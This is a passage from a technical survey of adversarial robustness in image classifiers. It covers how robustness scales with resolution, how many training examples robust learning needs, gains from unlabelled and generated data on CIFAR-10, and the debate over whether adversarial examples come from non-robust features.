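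For an ℓ2 attack, the corresponding quantity is the Euclidean length of the gradient. If the n gradients are similar in size and the sum of their sizes grows like √n, each is about 1/√n and the Euclidean length does not depend on n. The attacker then needs a perturbation of the same ℓ2 length at every resolution. Going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 multiplies the number of values by 39, so the mean squared error needed should fall 39-fold. For the best possible classifier on enlarged copies of the same image, this error should not fall.

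### 192 networks at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors used four kinds of network: MobileNet, ResNet-50, EfficientNet and a classifier built on CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions. Each had four versions, one without a defence and the others with adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input or denoising of the input. Across four resolutions and three datasets, this made 192 networks, each trained and tested at one resolution.

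The attack was PGD with a budget too large to limit it. It took up to 5,000 small steps and stopped as soon as the network's answer changed, which gives an estimate of the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The researchers reported the mean squared error at which 90% of the attacks on correctly classified images succeeded.

This error fell with resolution in nearly every case. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell about sixfold on Food-30 between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400, and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of dimensions increases, even though the classes also become more localized.

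Whether this is true depends on how one measures a perturbation. The total ℓ2 length is √(n × mean squared error), and n grows with resolution. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the seed images, the two measures move in opposite directions:

| | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 2.42 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.36 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ |
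| Total ℓ2 length | 1.72 | 2.22 | 3.80 | 4.55 |

The error per value falls by a factor of 5.6, while the total length rises by a factor of 2.6. An attacker with a fixed ℓ2 budget would find the larger images harder to attack. The same conversion for other networks gives a wide range of results:

| Dataset and network | Mean squared error falls by a factor of | Total ℓ2 length changes by a factor of |
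|---|---|---|
| Food-30, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Food-30, MobileNet, no defence | 28 | 1.2 |
| ResynthDB, EfficientNet, adversarial training | 23 | 1.3 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50, adversarial training | 235 | 0.4 |

The total length rose from the lowest resolution to the highest for every network on the seed and food images. On ResynthDB, it clearly fell for seven of the 16 combinations of network and defence, all of which used MobileNets or ResNets.

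The enlarged digits show that the total length of the perturbation should grow in proportion to the image's width if extra pixels carry no new information and the classifier is as good as possible. Going from 64 to 400 pixels wide should then increase it by a factor of 6.25. The networks on the seeds and the food fell short of this, so by this standard they became easier to attack, even where the total length rose. Most of them still did better than the constant length that the gradient argument predicts for random weights. The conclusion of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore holds for changes per pixel, which is probably the better measure of how visible the perturbation is, but it is wrong for a fixed ℓ2 budget on two of the three datasets.

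The ResynthDB results suggest that the task matters too. Identifying an image generator probably depends on traces too faint for a viewer to notice, and some of these may survive only at high resolution. A network that relies on them could be more accurate but easier to fool. Shrinking a real picture removes detail, so the experiments on real pictures change the available information along with the number of pixels. This doesn't happen in the digit experiments, because enlarging a digit adds no detail.

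### Targeted attacks

The same study also examined how much harder it is to make a network give one particular wrong answer than just any wrong answer. Under the bounded-density assumption of Shafahi and colleagues, the researchers proved that if the network assigns at least a share V of the cube to every class, the extra ℓ2 length needed is about √(ln(1/V)/π), whatever the number of pixels n. With V = 1/15, this is 0.93. The extra length becomes negligible compared with a perturbation whose length grows like √n.

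The researchers' own localization estimates undermine the assumption, so the experiments have to be judged without it. On the seeds, the mean squared error for a targeted attack, averaged over target classes, was 3.8 times that for an untargeted one at 64 × 64 and 2.3 times at 400 × 400. The ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6 on the food images and rose slightly on ResynthDB, from 3.5 to 3.9. Targeted attacks thus came to need smaller perturbations relative to untargeted ones on two datasets, but the absolute reduction in extra error that the researchers report depends on measuring the error per pixel. In total length, the extra perturbation needed on the food images grew from about 1.7 to 3.2.

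### The data or the network?

CLIP offers a partial test because it resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so the network receives the same number of values at all four resolutions. For the undefended CLIP classifier on Food-30, the mean squared error the attacker needed still fell by a factor of 6.5 as resolution rose, which the size of the network's input cannot explain. A possible reason is that a 64 × 64 picture lets the attacker draw only coarse patterns, which resizing then stretches, while a larger picture also allows fine ones.

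Adversarial training, like regularization, tends to reduce gradients, so if the explanation of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues is right, it should make robustness depend less on resolution. It did on Food-30, though only barely for EfficientNet. The error there fell by a factor of 28 for the undefended MobileNet and 14 for the adversarially trained one, and by factors of 7.9 and 5.6 for the same two versions of ResNet-50. On ResynthDB, adversarial training instead raised the factor from 92 to 342 for MobileNet and from 132 to 235 for ResNet-50.

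The adversarial training in this study was unusual because it stopped perturbing each training image as soon as the network's prediction changed, so the networks trained mostly on images just across the decision boundary. The study also used the same number of training images at every resolution, about 3,600 for the seeds, even though larger images may need more. Malekzadeh Goradel and her co-authors leave open whether the geometry of high dimensions, the distribution of the images or the design of the networks is mainly responsible.

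## How many training examples robustness needs, and where they come from

The theoretical limits so far apply to a classifier that knows the data distribution exactly, but a real learner sees only a finite sample. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied how much larger that sample must be for high robust accuracy than for high clean accuracy, and found that it depends on the distribution.

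### One example or many

Their first model is the pair of Gaussian classes used earlier, centred at μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The vector μ has length √d, so its coordinates are around 1 in size, and σ is proportional to d^(1/4). The learner does not know μ. It gets n examples x₁, …, xₙ with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1, and averages them after reversing the sign of those from the second class:

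w = (y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)/n.

This average is an estimate of μ. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies each coordinate by the matching weight in w, adds the products, and outputs 1 if the total is positive.

Schmidt and his co-authors proved the following for an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε:

- If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), a single example gives a clean error of at most 1%, with high probability.
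- For larger budgets, up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. This requires a smaller constant in the limit on σ.
- If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 ln d), every learning method has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is hardly better than always giving the same answer.

Since σ² is proportional to √d, the last two results differ only by constants and a factor of ln d. The number of examples needed for robustness therefore grows roughly as √d, whatever the algorithm, while one example is enough for clean accuracy.

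A calculation for d = 3,072, as in CIFAR-10, shows where the difference comes from. Let σ = 5 and let every coordinate of μ be 1 or −1. After n examples, each weight is the correct value plus noise with standard deviation s = 5/√n. If m is the average absolute size of the weights, then

robust error ≈ Φ(−√d · (1 − εm) / (σ√(1 + s²))).

With one example, 42% of the weights have the wrong sign. The clean error is still only about 1.5%, because most of the noise cancels out when the classifier adds up 3,072 products. But the attacker can shift the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise does not cancel in that sum, and it raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4.07. With ε = 0.25, the attacker can therefore shift the total by 1.02d, slightly more than d, the average total for an unperturbed input of class 1.

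| Training examples | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.25 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 51% | 99% |
| 5 | below 0.001% | 1% | 46% |
| 15 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 1% |

The published bounds are much cruder than this at the size of a CIFAR-10 image. At ε = 1/4, the sufficient number is 4√d, or 222 examples, but this is guaranteed only if σ is below 0.23, where one example would be enough. If σ grows from 5 in proportion to d^(1/4), the lower bound does not reach one example until d is about 23 million, roughly the number of values in an eight-megapixel colour photograph. The theorems show how the requirement grows with dimension, but they are almost no help in estimating how many images a dataset like CIFAR-10 should have.

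The proof of the lower bound starts from the best estimate of μ that can be made from the training examples, which is their average w multiplied by n/(σ² + n). If n is small compared with σ², all coordinates of this estimate are small. To anyone who has only the training examples, a new input from the first class looks like a draw from a Gaussian centred at the estimate, and one from the second class like a draw from a Gaussian centred at its negative. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs in the first class and add it to inputs in the second, which makes the two classes indistinguishable. The attacker needs only the training data, not the classifier. The classes may still be far enough apart for a learner with more examples to separate them robustly.

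### Two-valued data need no extra examples

In the second model, called the Bernoulli model, every coordinate is −1 or 1, like an idealised MNIST digit. The first class has a pattern θ of d such values, and the second has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an input matches the pattern of its class with probability 1/2 + τ, independently of the others.

One example again suffices for a clean error of at most β, with high probability, if

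τ ≥ (ln(1/β)/(2d))^(1/4).

For d = 3,072 and β = 1%, τ must be at least 0.165, which means each coordinate matches its pattern at least about two-thirds of the time. For any attack budget below 1, the classifier can undo the attack by rounding each coordinate to −1 or 1 before using it, as with binarized images. The same single example is then enough for a robust error of 1%.

A linear classifier cannot round its inputs, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that for budgets above 3τ, about 0.5 in this example, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, even with unlimited data. At smaller budgets, around τ, a linear classifier can be robust, but the number of examples it needs grows roughly as √d. Two distributions that are equally easy to learn without an attacker can therefore require very different amounts of data when there is an attacker, and the kind of classifier can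 matter as much as the data.

### Smaller training sets of real images

Schmidt and colleagues looked for the same gap in real images by training networks on nested subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and test budget, they reported the best result over several training budgets and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, whose full training set has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

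Replacing the first layer of the MNIST networks with a fixed layer that makes thresholding easy let them become robust with far fewer images. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, as the Bernoulli model would suggest, since CIFAR-10 images are not close to two-valued.

A larger CIFAR-10 network had a clean test accuracy of about 87%, but its robust accuracy was 47% on test images, about 50 points lower than on its training images. Schmidt and his co-authors suggested that the dataset might be too small for standard networks to learn robustly. But an experiment with one training method cannot show that the images contain too little information. As they acknowledge, the lower bound applies to learners that must work for almost any μ, and a method that uses prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples. Real images may also be much less noisy than the model's data.

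### Unlabelled images

In the Gaussian model, most of the extra examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved this for a procedure called self-training:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train the final classifier on these inputs and their guessed labels.

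They choose σ so that n₀ labelled examples give a clean error of at most 1/3. For a robust error of at most 0.1%, their bounds then require

- 4ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ labelled examples, or
- n₀ labelled examples and 288ε²√(d/n₀) · n₀ unlabelled ones.

The second option uses about 72 times as many inputs, but this factor does not grow with the dimension, and the number of labels stays at n₀. It works because the average in step 3 only has to point in the direction of μ. Inputs with correct guesses move the average towards μ and those with wrong guesses move it away, so it points towards μ when most guesses are correct and the noise in the inputs averages out. In the earlier example with σ = 5, a classifier trained on one labelled input would guess about 98.5% of labels correctly, so 15 unlabelled inputs would be nearly as useful as 15 labelled ones.

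Irrelevant inputs make learning from unlabelled data less efficient. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs come from the two classes and the rest are pure noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs. When half of the inputs are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many inputs in total.

Carmon and his co-authors then tried robust self-training on CIFAR-10, using adversarial training in step 3. They added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 came from, leaving out any close to test images. Robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget rose from 55.4% to 62.5%, and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 89.7%. A later evaluation with AutoAttack lowered the 62.5% to 59.53%. When they used ordinary training in step 3 with the same images, clean accuracy was 96.4% but robust accuracy was zero, so the extra images improved robustness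 only in combination with adversarial training.

SVHN has real labels for its extra images, which allows a direct comparison at a budget of 4/255:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

Nearly all of the gain came from the images rather than their labels. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also proved a version of the result for Gaussian classes.

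In another of Carmon's experiments, training with 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the 500,000 extra pictures beat adversarial training on all 50,000 labelled images. The 8,000 figure is a slight undercount of the labels involved, because the researchers had selected the extra pictures with a classifier trained to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes. The extra pictures had diminishing returns, with the first 100,000 producing about half the gain from all 500,000.

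### When more data hurts

More examples can also make a robust classifier worse on clean inputs. In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) studied Gaussian classes with a linear loss and weights limited to between −W and W, and described three regimes that depend on the attack budget. When the budget is small, more data always lowers the loss on clean inputs. When it is slightly smaller than the coordinates of μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again as data is added. When it is larger than those coordinates, the loss eventually rises and keeps rising.

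A single coordinate is enough to explain the last regime. Let u be the average of the yᵢxᵢ. A weight w has a worst-case training loss of −wu + ε|w|, so the best weight is W if u is above ε, −W if u is below −ε, and zero in between. Suppose μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5. With four examples, u exceeds 1.5 by chance 31% of the time, and the classifier uses the coordinate correctly. With 100 examples, this happens only 0.6% of the time. More data bring u closer to μ, which is below ε, so robust training usually ignores the coordinate because the attacker can reverse it, even though it would have helped on clean inputs.

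The middle regime is doubtful in this model. The paper's proof relies on a formula that gives the weight the wrong sign whenever u lies between −ε and ε. The classifier is supposed to minimise the worst-case loss, but this weight maximises it. With the correct weight of zero, the clean loss falls steadily at every budget smaller than the coordinates of μ. Min and colleagues did see the error rate rise and then fall when they simulated a different classifier with μ = σ = 1 and budgets between 0.7 and 1.

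They also give a two-dimensional example in which the two classes lie at heights μ and −μ at each position along a line. An attacker whose budget exceeds 2μ can push a point past the height of the opposite class. To classify a training point robustly, the boundary must therefore bend so far that it misclassifies the opposite class at that position. Each new position in the training set adds another such error.

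In these examples, the attacker can erase all or nearly all of the difference between the classes. Researchers try to choose budgets for images that prevent this. The rising loss is also measured without an attack. In Carmon's experiments, extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy.

### Robustness on a substitute distribution

Collecting more real images is expensive, but a generative model can produce as many new ones as a researcher wants. The distribution of generated images will differ somewhat from that of real images. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound on how much this difference can reduce robustness.

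For a classifier h and a distribution D, let R(h, D) be the average distance from an input to the nearest point that h labels wrongly. If h already gets the input wrong, the distance is zero. For a real distribution D and a substitute D′ with the same class proportions,

|R(h, D) − R(h, D′)| ≤ W(D, D′).

W is the conditional Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance needed to move each class of D′ onto the same class of D, averaged over the classes. The bound holds for every classifier because moving an input changes its distance to the nearest error by at most the distance moved.

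R is an average distance, which is different from robust accuracy. If half of the inputs are at distance 0 from an error and half at distance 2, R is 1, the same as if every input were at distance 1. At a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second. The same reasoning does give a guarantee for robust accuracy, but only if the classifier withstands a larger budget on the substitute. For any extra margin t,

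robust accuracy on D at budget ε ≥ robust accuracy on D′ at budget ε + t, minus W/t.

With t = 0.5, for example, a distance W of 0.05 would mean a loss of up to ten percentage points. W is hard to estimate from samples of real images, so the theorem gives a reason to expect a closer substitute to work better but cannot be used to predict how well a particular one will work.

### Choosing a generator

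Sehwag and his co-authors therefore looked for a measure of closeness that they could compute. An ordinary classifier trained to distinguish generated images from real ones is no help. Even a small network did this almost perfectly for every generator they tried, though the difference might be only a faint trace. They made the task harder by letting an attacker perturb the images:

1. Train a network adversarially to tell real images from generated ones at a given budget.
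2. Measure its robust accuracy, which is 50% if it can only guess.
3. Repeat this at increasing budgets and plot the results.
4. Compute the area between the curve and the 50% line.

Sehwag and colleagues call this area ARC. If the attacker can make generated images pass for real ones with small changes, the curve drops quickly and ARC is small. They proved that W is at least four times ARC when the classes have equal probabilities, so a large ARC means that the distributions are far apart, but a small one does not guarantee that they are close.

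The experimental evidence for ARC is better. The researchers produced a million images with each of seven generators, adversarially trained a network on those images alone, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. The table shows five of the seven. FID, the usual measure of image quality, compares the statistics of features that a recognition network extracts from real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

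| Generator | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| E2GAN | 11.26 | 1.19 | 39.6% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

ARC ranked all seven generators in the correct order, while FID ranked StyleGAN first and DiffBigGAN ahead of WGAN-ALP. The best generator, DDPM, is a diffusion model, which creates an image by gradually removing noise. The others are generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

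Training a larger network on real and DDPM images together raised its robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6% and its clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. Adding StyleGAN images instead lowered robust accuracy to 52.5%. Certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 rose to 66.2%, from 58.6% for Carmon's baseline. Carmon's 500,000 extra real images gave 63.8%. The gains were smaller on other datasets, such as 3.2 points on photographs of faces and 0.3 on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet. Using the discriminator to choose the most realistic individual images added about half a point or less on CIFAR-10.

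### New images from the same 50,000

A network trained on the real training set reached 48.7% robust accuracy. One trained only on DDPM images was more robust, which is surprising because the generator had learned from those same real images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) studied why such images help in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*. Their method resembles robust self-training, but the unlabelled images come from a generative model. An ordinary classifier labels these images, and the network is then adversarially trained on both the generated and real images.

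To find out how good the generated images must be, they replaced the generator with a very crude one. For each class, they fitted a Gaussian to its 5,000 training images and drew 100,000 samples, which look like coloured blurs. Mixing these into training, with 80% real images in each batch, raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. When fewer than half of the images were real, robust accuracy fell.

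Gowal and his co-authors explain this with conditions under which generated images are as good as real ones for a network of unlimited capacity:

- The ordinary classifier labels all realistic images correctly.
- The generator almost never produces images that are adversarial for that classifier, since these would get wrong labels.
- Every kind of realistic image has some chance of appearing.

The last condition does not require most samples to be realistic, which is why blurry samples can help. A network with limited capacity wastes some of that capacity on unrealistic samples, so its generated data should match the real distribution. These conditions are sufficient in an ideal case, but no real classifier meets the first one exactly.

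With DDPM images, their best network reached a robust accuracy of 66.10%, compared with previous bests of 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with extra real images. All the information about CIFAR-10 came from its 50,000 training images, so they must have contained enough for at least this level of robustness. The earlier shortage of data arose at least partly because adversarial training did not use all the information in those images. The generated images plausibly help because the generator's design supplies some of the prior knowledge about images that Schmidt and colleagues had mentioned as a way around their lower bound.

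Simpler ways of producing variants, such as cutting out patches of an image, had not worked for Carmon and others. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) found that these methods can help significantly when the final network uses weights averaged over the course of training.

### Hundreds of millions of images

Better diffusion models raised robust accuracy further. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 73.71%. The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack or a similar combination of attacks, at a budget of 8/255.

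| Year | Training images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, Mądry and colleagues | 50,000 real | 44.0% |
| 2019, Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 more, real but unlabelled | 59.53% |
| 2021, Gowal and colleagues | real and generated | 66.10% |
| 2023, Wang and colleagues | real and generated, better generator | 70.69% |
| 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues | 500 million samples, mostly generated | 73.71% |

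Networks and training methods also improved over this period, so data cannot account for the whole increase. The comparisons that changed only the data suggest gains of about seven to nine points over training on the 50,000 real images alone.

Bartoldson and his co-authors wanted to know how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, at several levels of image quality. In general, each network saw each image only once. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack, such as

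loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. A, α and β are fitted constants. B and E depend on image quality, as measured by FID. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E remains. The fitted formula also predicted the losses for two sets of generated images that had played no part in the fitting.

Lower-quality images raised the loss at a given amount of computation and made it better to use additional computation for a larger network than for more images. With high-quality images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. Following this rule, the researchers reached 71.59% with the same training computation as Wang and colleagues and a network less than a third the size. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%.

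The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect images and unlimited computation. Reaching human performance, which the researchers also put at about 90%, would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. Their largest training run used somewhat more than 10²¹ operations, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that training methods stay the same.

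### Attacked images that have changed class

Accuracy under attack could plateau below 100% because the perturbations sometimes change what an image shows. The best network got 2,629 of the 10,000 test images wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions of these images. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. The others showed nothing clear.

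Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming people would classify all the other 7,371 images correctly. This is close to the predicted plateau, and the researchers conclude that the attacks themselves cause the limit. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

The study gives good reason to doubt that the correct label always stays the same under a perturbation budget of 8/255, but the 90% figure is less certain. Three of the researchers judged the images, and small, blurry pictures are hard to classify even without an attack. Their accuracy was about 25% higher on the unperturbed versions of the same images, but they still misread more than a tenth of them. Errors that occur even without an attack would therefore account for three or four of the 9.5 points of human error. The attacks also targeted one network, and a different network would lead to different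 perturbations, so 727 is not a fixed property of the test set.

### Progress since 2024

The record in Bunzel's 2026 comparison, 75.28%, is only about 1.5 percentage points above the 2024 result, which fits the prediction that further gains would be slow. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses diffusion models for additional images and also uses their internal representations of images as an extra signal during adversarial training. For a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, the extra signal raised robust accuracy from 67.31% to 67.86% and clean accuracy from 92.44% to 93.17%.

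*Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) trains classifiers on top of a diffusion model, without adversarial training. These classifiers had a clean accuracy of 71% to 82%. They were clearly more robust than classifiers built on other pre-trained networks, but less robust than the best adversarially trained ones. Diffusion models may therefore help partly through the features they learn, as well as by supplying many images.

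## How training turns the structure of data into fragile classifiers

The two concentric spheres task has a simple robust solution, but standard networks rarely find it. The same seems to be true of photographs. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labels about 95% of clean images correctly and almost none under attack, while other networks reach 75% under attack on the same images. Ordinary training must therefore produce fragile solutions even when more robust ones exist. Researchers have proposed three reasons: some patterns in the data are accurate but easy to reverse, some directions in the data give training nothing to correct, and gradient descent tends to merge several distinct patterns into one.

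### Patterns that predict the label but are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, blame the patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of 1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

and robustly useful if this average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst change to each input:

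E[min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature is useful on clean data, but a perturbation within the budget can reverse its correlation with the label. Ordinary training favors features only for their usefulness on clean data, so it does not penalize non-robust ones.

Their theory uses Gaussian classes that vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose that an input has two coordinates. The first averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation 0.5. The second averages 0.1 and −0.1, with standard deviation 0.05. Each coordinate alone gives a clean error of 2.3%. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, so the weights are 4 and 40. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.2:

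| Classifier | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates, most accurate weights | 0.23% | 51% |
| First coordinate only | 2.3% | 5.5% |

The second coordinate is a non-robust feature. Its class means are 0.2 apart, so an attacker who uses the whole perturbation budget on it can shift it from one class mean to the other. Ilyas et al. proved that robust training in such a model has roughly the same effect as adding some variance in every direction. Adding 0.04 to both variances would reduce the first weight from 4 to 3.4 and the second from 40 to 2.4.

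In this example, making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy, but Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which one boundary is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training on that data with standard losses still produces an accurate but fragile boundary, and only robust training produces the better one.

### A training set with mostly robust features

To test the idea on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10:

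1. Train a network adversarially. The values in its last hidden layer serve as the list of robust features.
2. For each training image x, start from a different, randomly chosen training image, or from noise.
3. Adjust the pixels of the starting image by gradient descent until its last-layer values match those of x.
4. Give the result the label of x.

The starting image is unrelated to the label, so any remnant of it cannot help a classifier. The researchers trained a new network in the ordinary way on the altered images and tested it on the original test set. As a control, they built a second set of altered images using the last layer of an ordinary network.

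| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust set made from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust set made from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, control set made from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

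Ordinary training on the altered images thus produced a moderately robust network. These results predate AutoAttack, but the 48.27% figure levelled off when the researchers ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps. The result also holds for architectures other than the one that supplied the features, so the altered images don't merely encode one network's weights.

The new networks are still much less robust than the adversarially trained one, especially at the usual budget of 0.5. Part of the loss comes from the mismatch between altered and original images. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.33% on the altered training images, 62.49% on test images altered in the same way and 48.27% on the original test images. The experiment shows that robustness can pass from one network to another through the images alone, but it still depends on adversarial training in step 1 to produce that robustness.

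### Learning from images that look mislabelled

For the opposite experiment, Ilyas and his co-authors built a training set in which only non-robust features matched the labels. They chose a wrong class t for each image, used PGD to make an ordinary network classify the image as t while changing it by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, and relabelled it as t. A picture of a cat, changed too little for a person to notice, might now have the label "dog". They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

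| | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original training set | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| New label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| New label always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is more surprising because the visible content misleads the network. If every cat has the label "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will call the cats in the test set dogs. The network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also occurs in unperturbed photographs. When the researchers used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, accuracy fell to 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with shifted labels.

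Non-robust features also explain why perturbations made for one network often fool another, since both networks have learned the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted-label images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the original network's perturbations fooled most often.

### Objections, and the reply

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several comments on this work in the online journal *Distill*, objected that PGD can add a small amount of a robust feature to an image. If the labels are random, that small amount may be the only visible clue, and a network can learn from it. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features with proven robustness from the random-label images, and it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. (Goh compares this with 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10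 figure is 63.3%.) With shifted labels the same method gave 6.81%, worse than guessing, so this objection does not undermine the 43.7% result.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made perturbations that carry no reusable information. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping ten other networks on the right one. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 it fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment:

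| Perturbations used for training | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the new perturbations, the network learned to associate the visible content with its wrong label. Some adversarial perturbations therefore exploit quirks of a single network.

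Nakkiran also built a task without any fragile pattern. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or 1 and a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can tell black from white under any ℓ∞ attack below 0.9. Nakkiran trained a residual network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on nearly every test image. The fragility came from fitting the wrong labels, since the same network was robust after one pass through the data.

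Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept both results in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They claim that some perturbations reverse features that help on new images, so removing bugs would not be enough to prevent adversarial examples. They say they never meant that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset alone is responsible for them. Perturbations that neither transfer nor teach a new network anything are consistent with their account of transfer. To the suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one, they answer that they had proposed that it copies the old network's features, and that this could not produce accuracy on real images if the features were useless.

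They overstate one point in their reply, arguing that networks trained on the shifted-label set rely more on non-robust features than on visible content, and that this rules out a small leak of information as the explanation. In Nakkiran's ℓ∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the networks relied more on visible content, 40.4% to 23.7%. Which kind of feature dominates depends on the attack and the budget. There is good evidence that these photographs contain non-robust features, but nobody has measured what share of a typical network's fragility they cause.

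Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can define a non-robust feature that has the same value on every real image and differs only on other inputs. Whether a feature is robust therefore depends partly on how a classifier behaves on inputs unlike the data, and the data do not determine that behavior. The title of *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead points to a cause inside the network, superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons.

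### Directions in which training corrects nothing

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study exactly what happens away from the data. Their network has m neurons and computes

N(x) = u₁ · max(0, w₁·x) + … + uₘ · max(0, wₘ·x).

ReLU is the function max(0, z). The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class, and training adjusts the weight vectors w. All d-dimensional training inputs lie in a flat subspace P, which leaves ℓ directions perpendicular to P in which the inputs do not vary.

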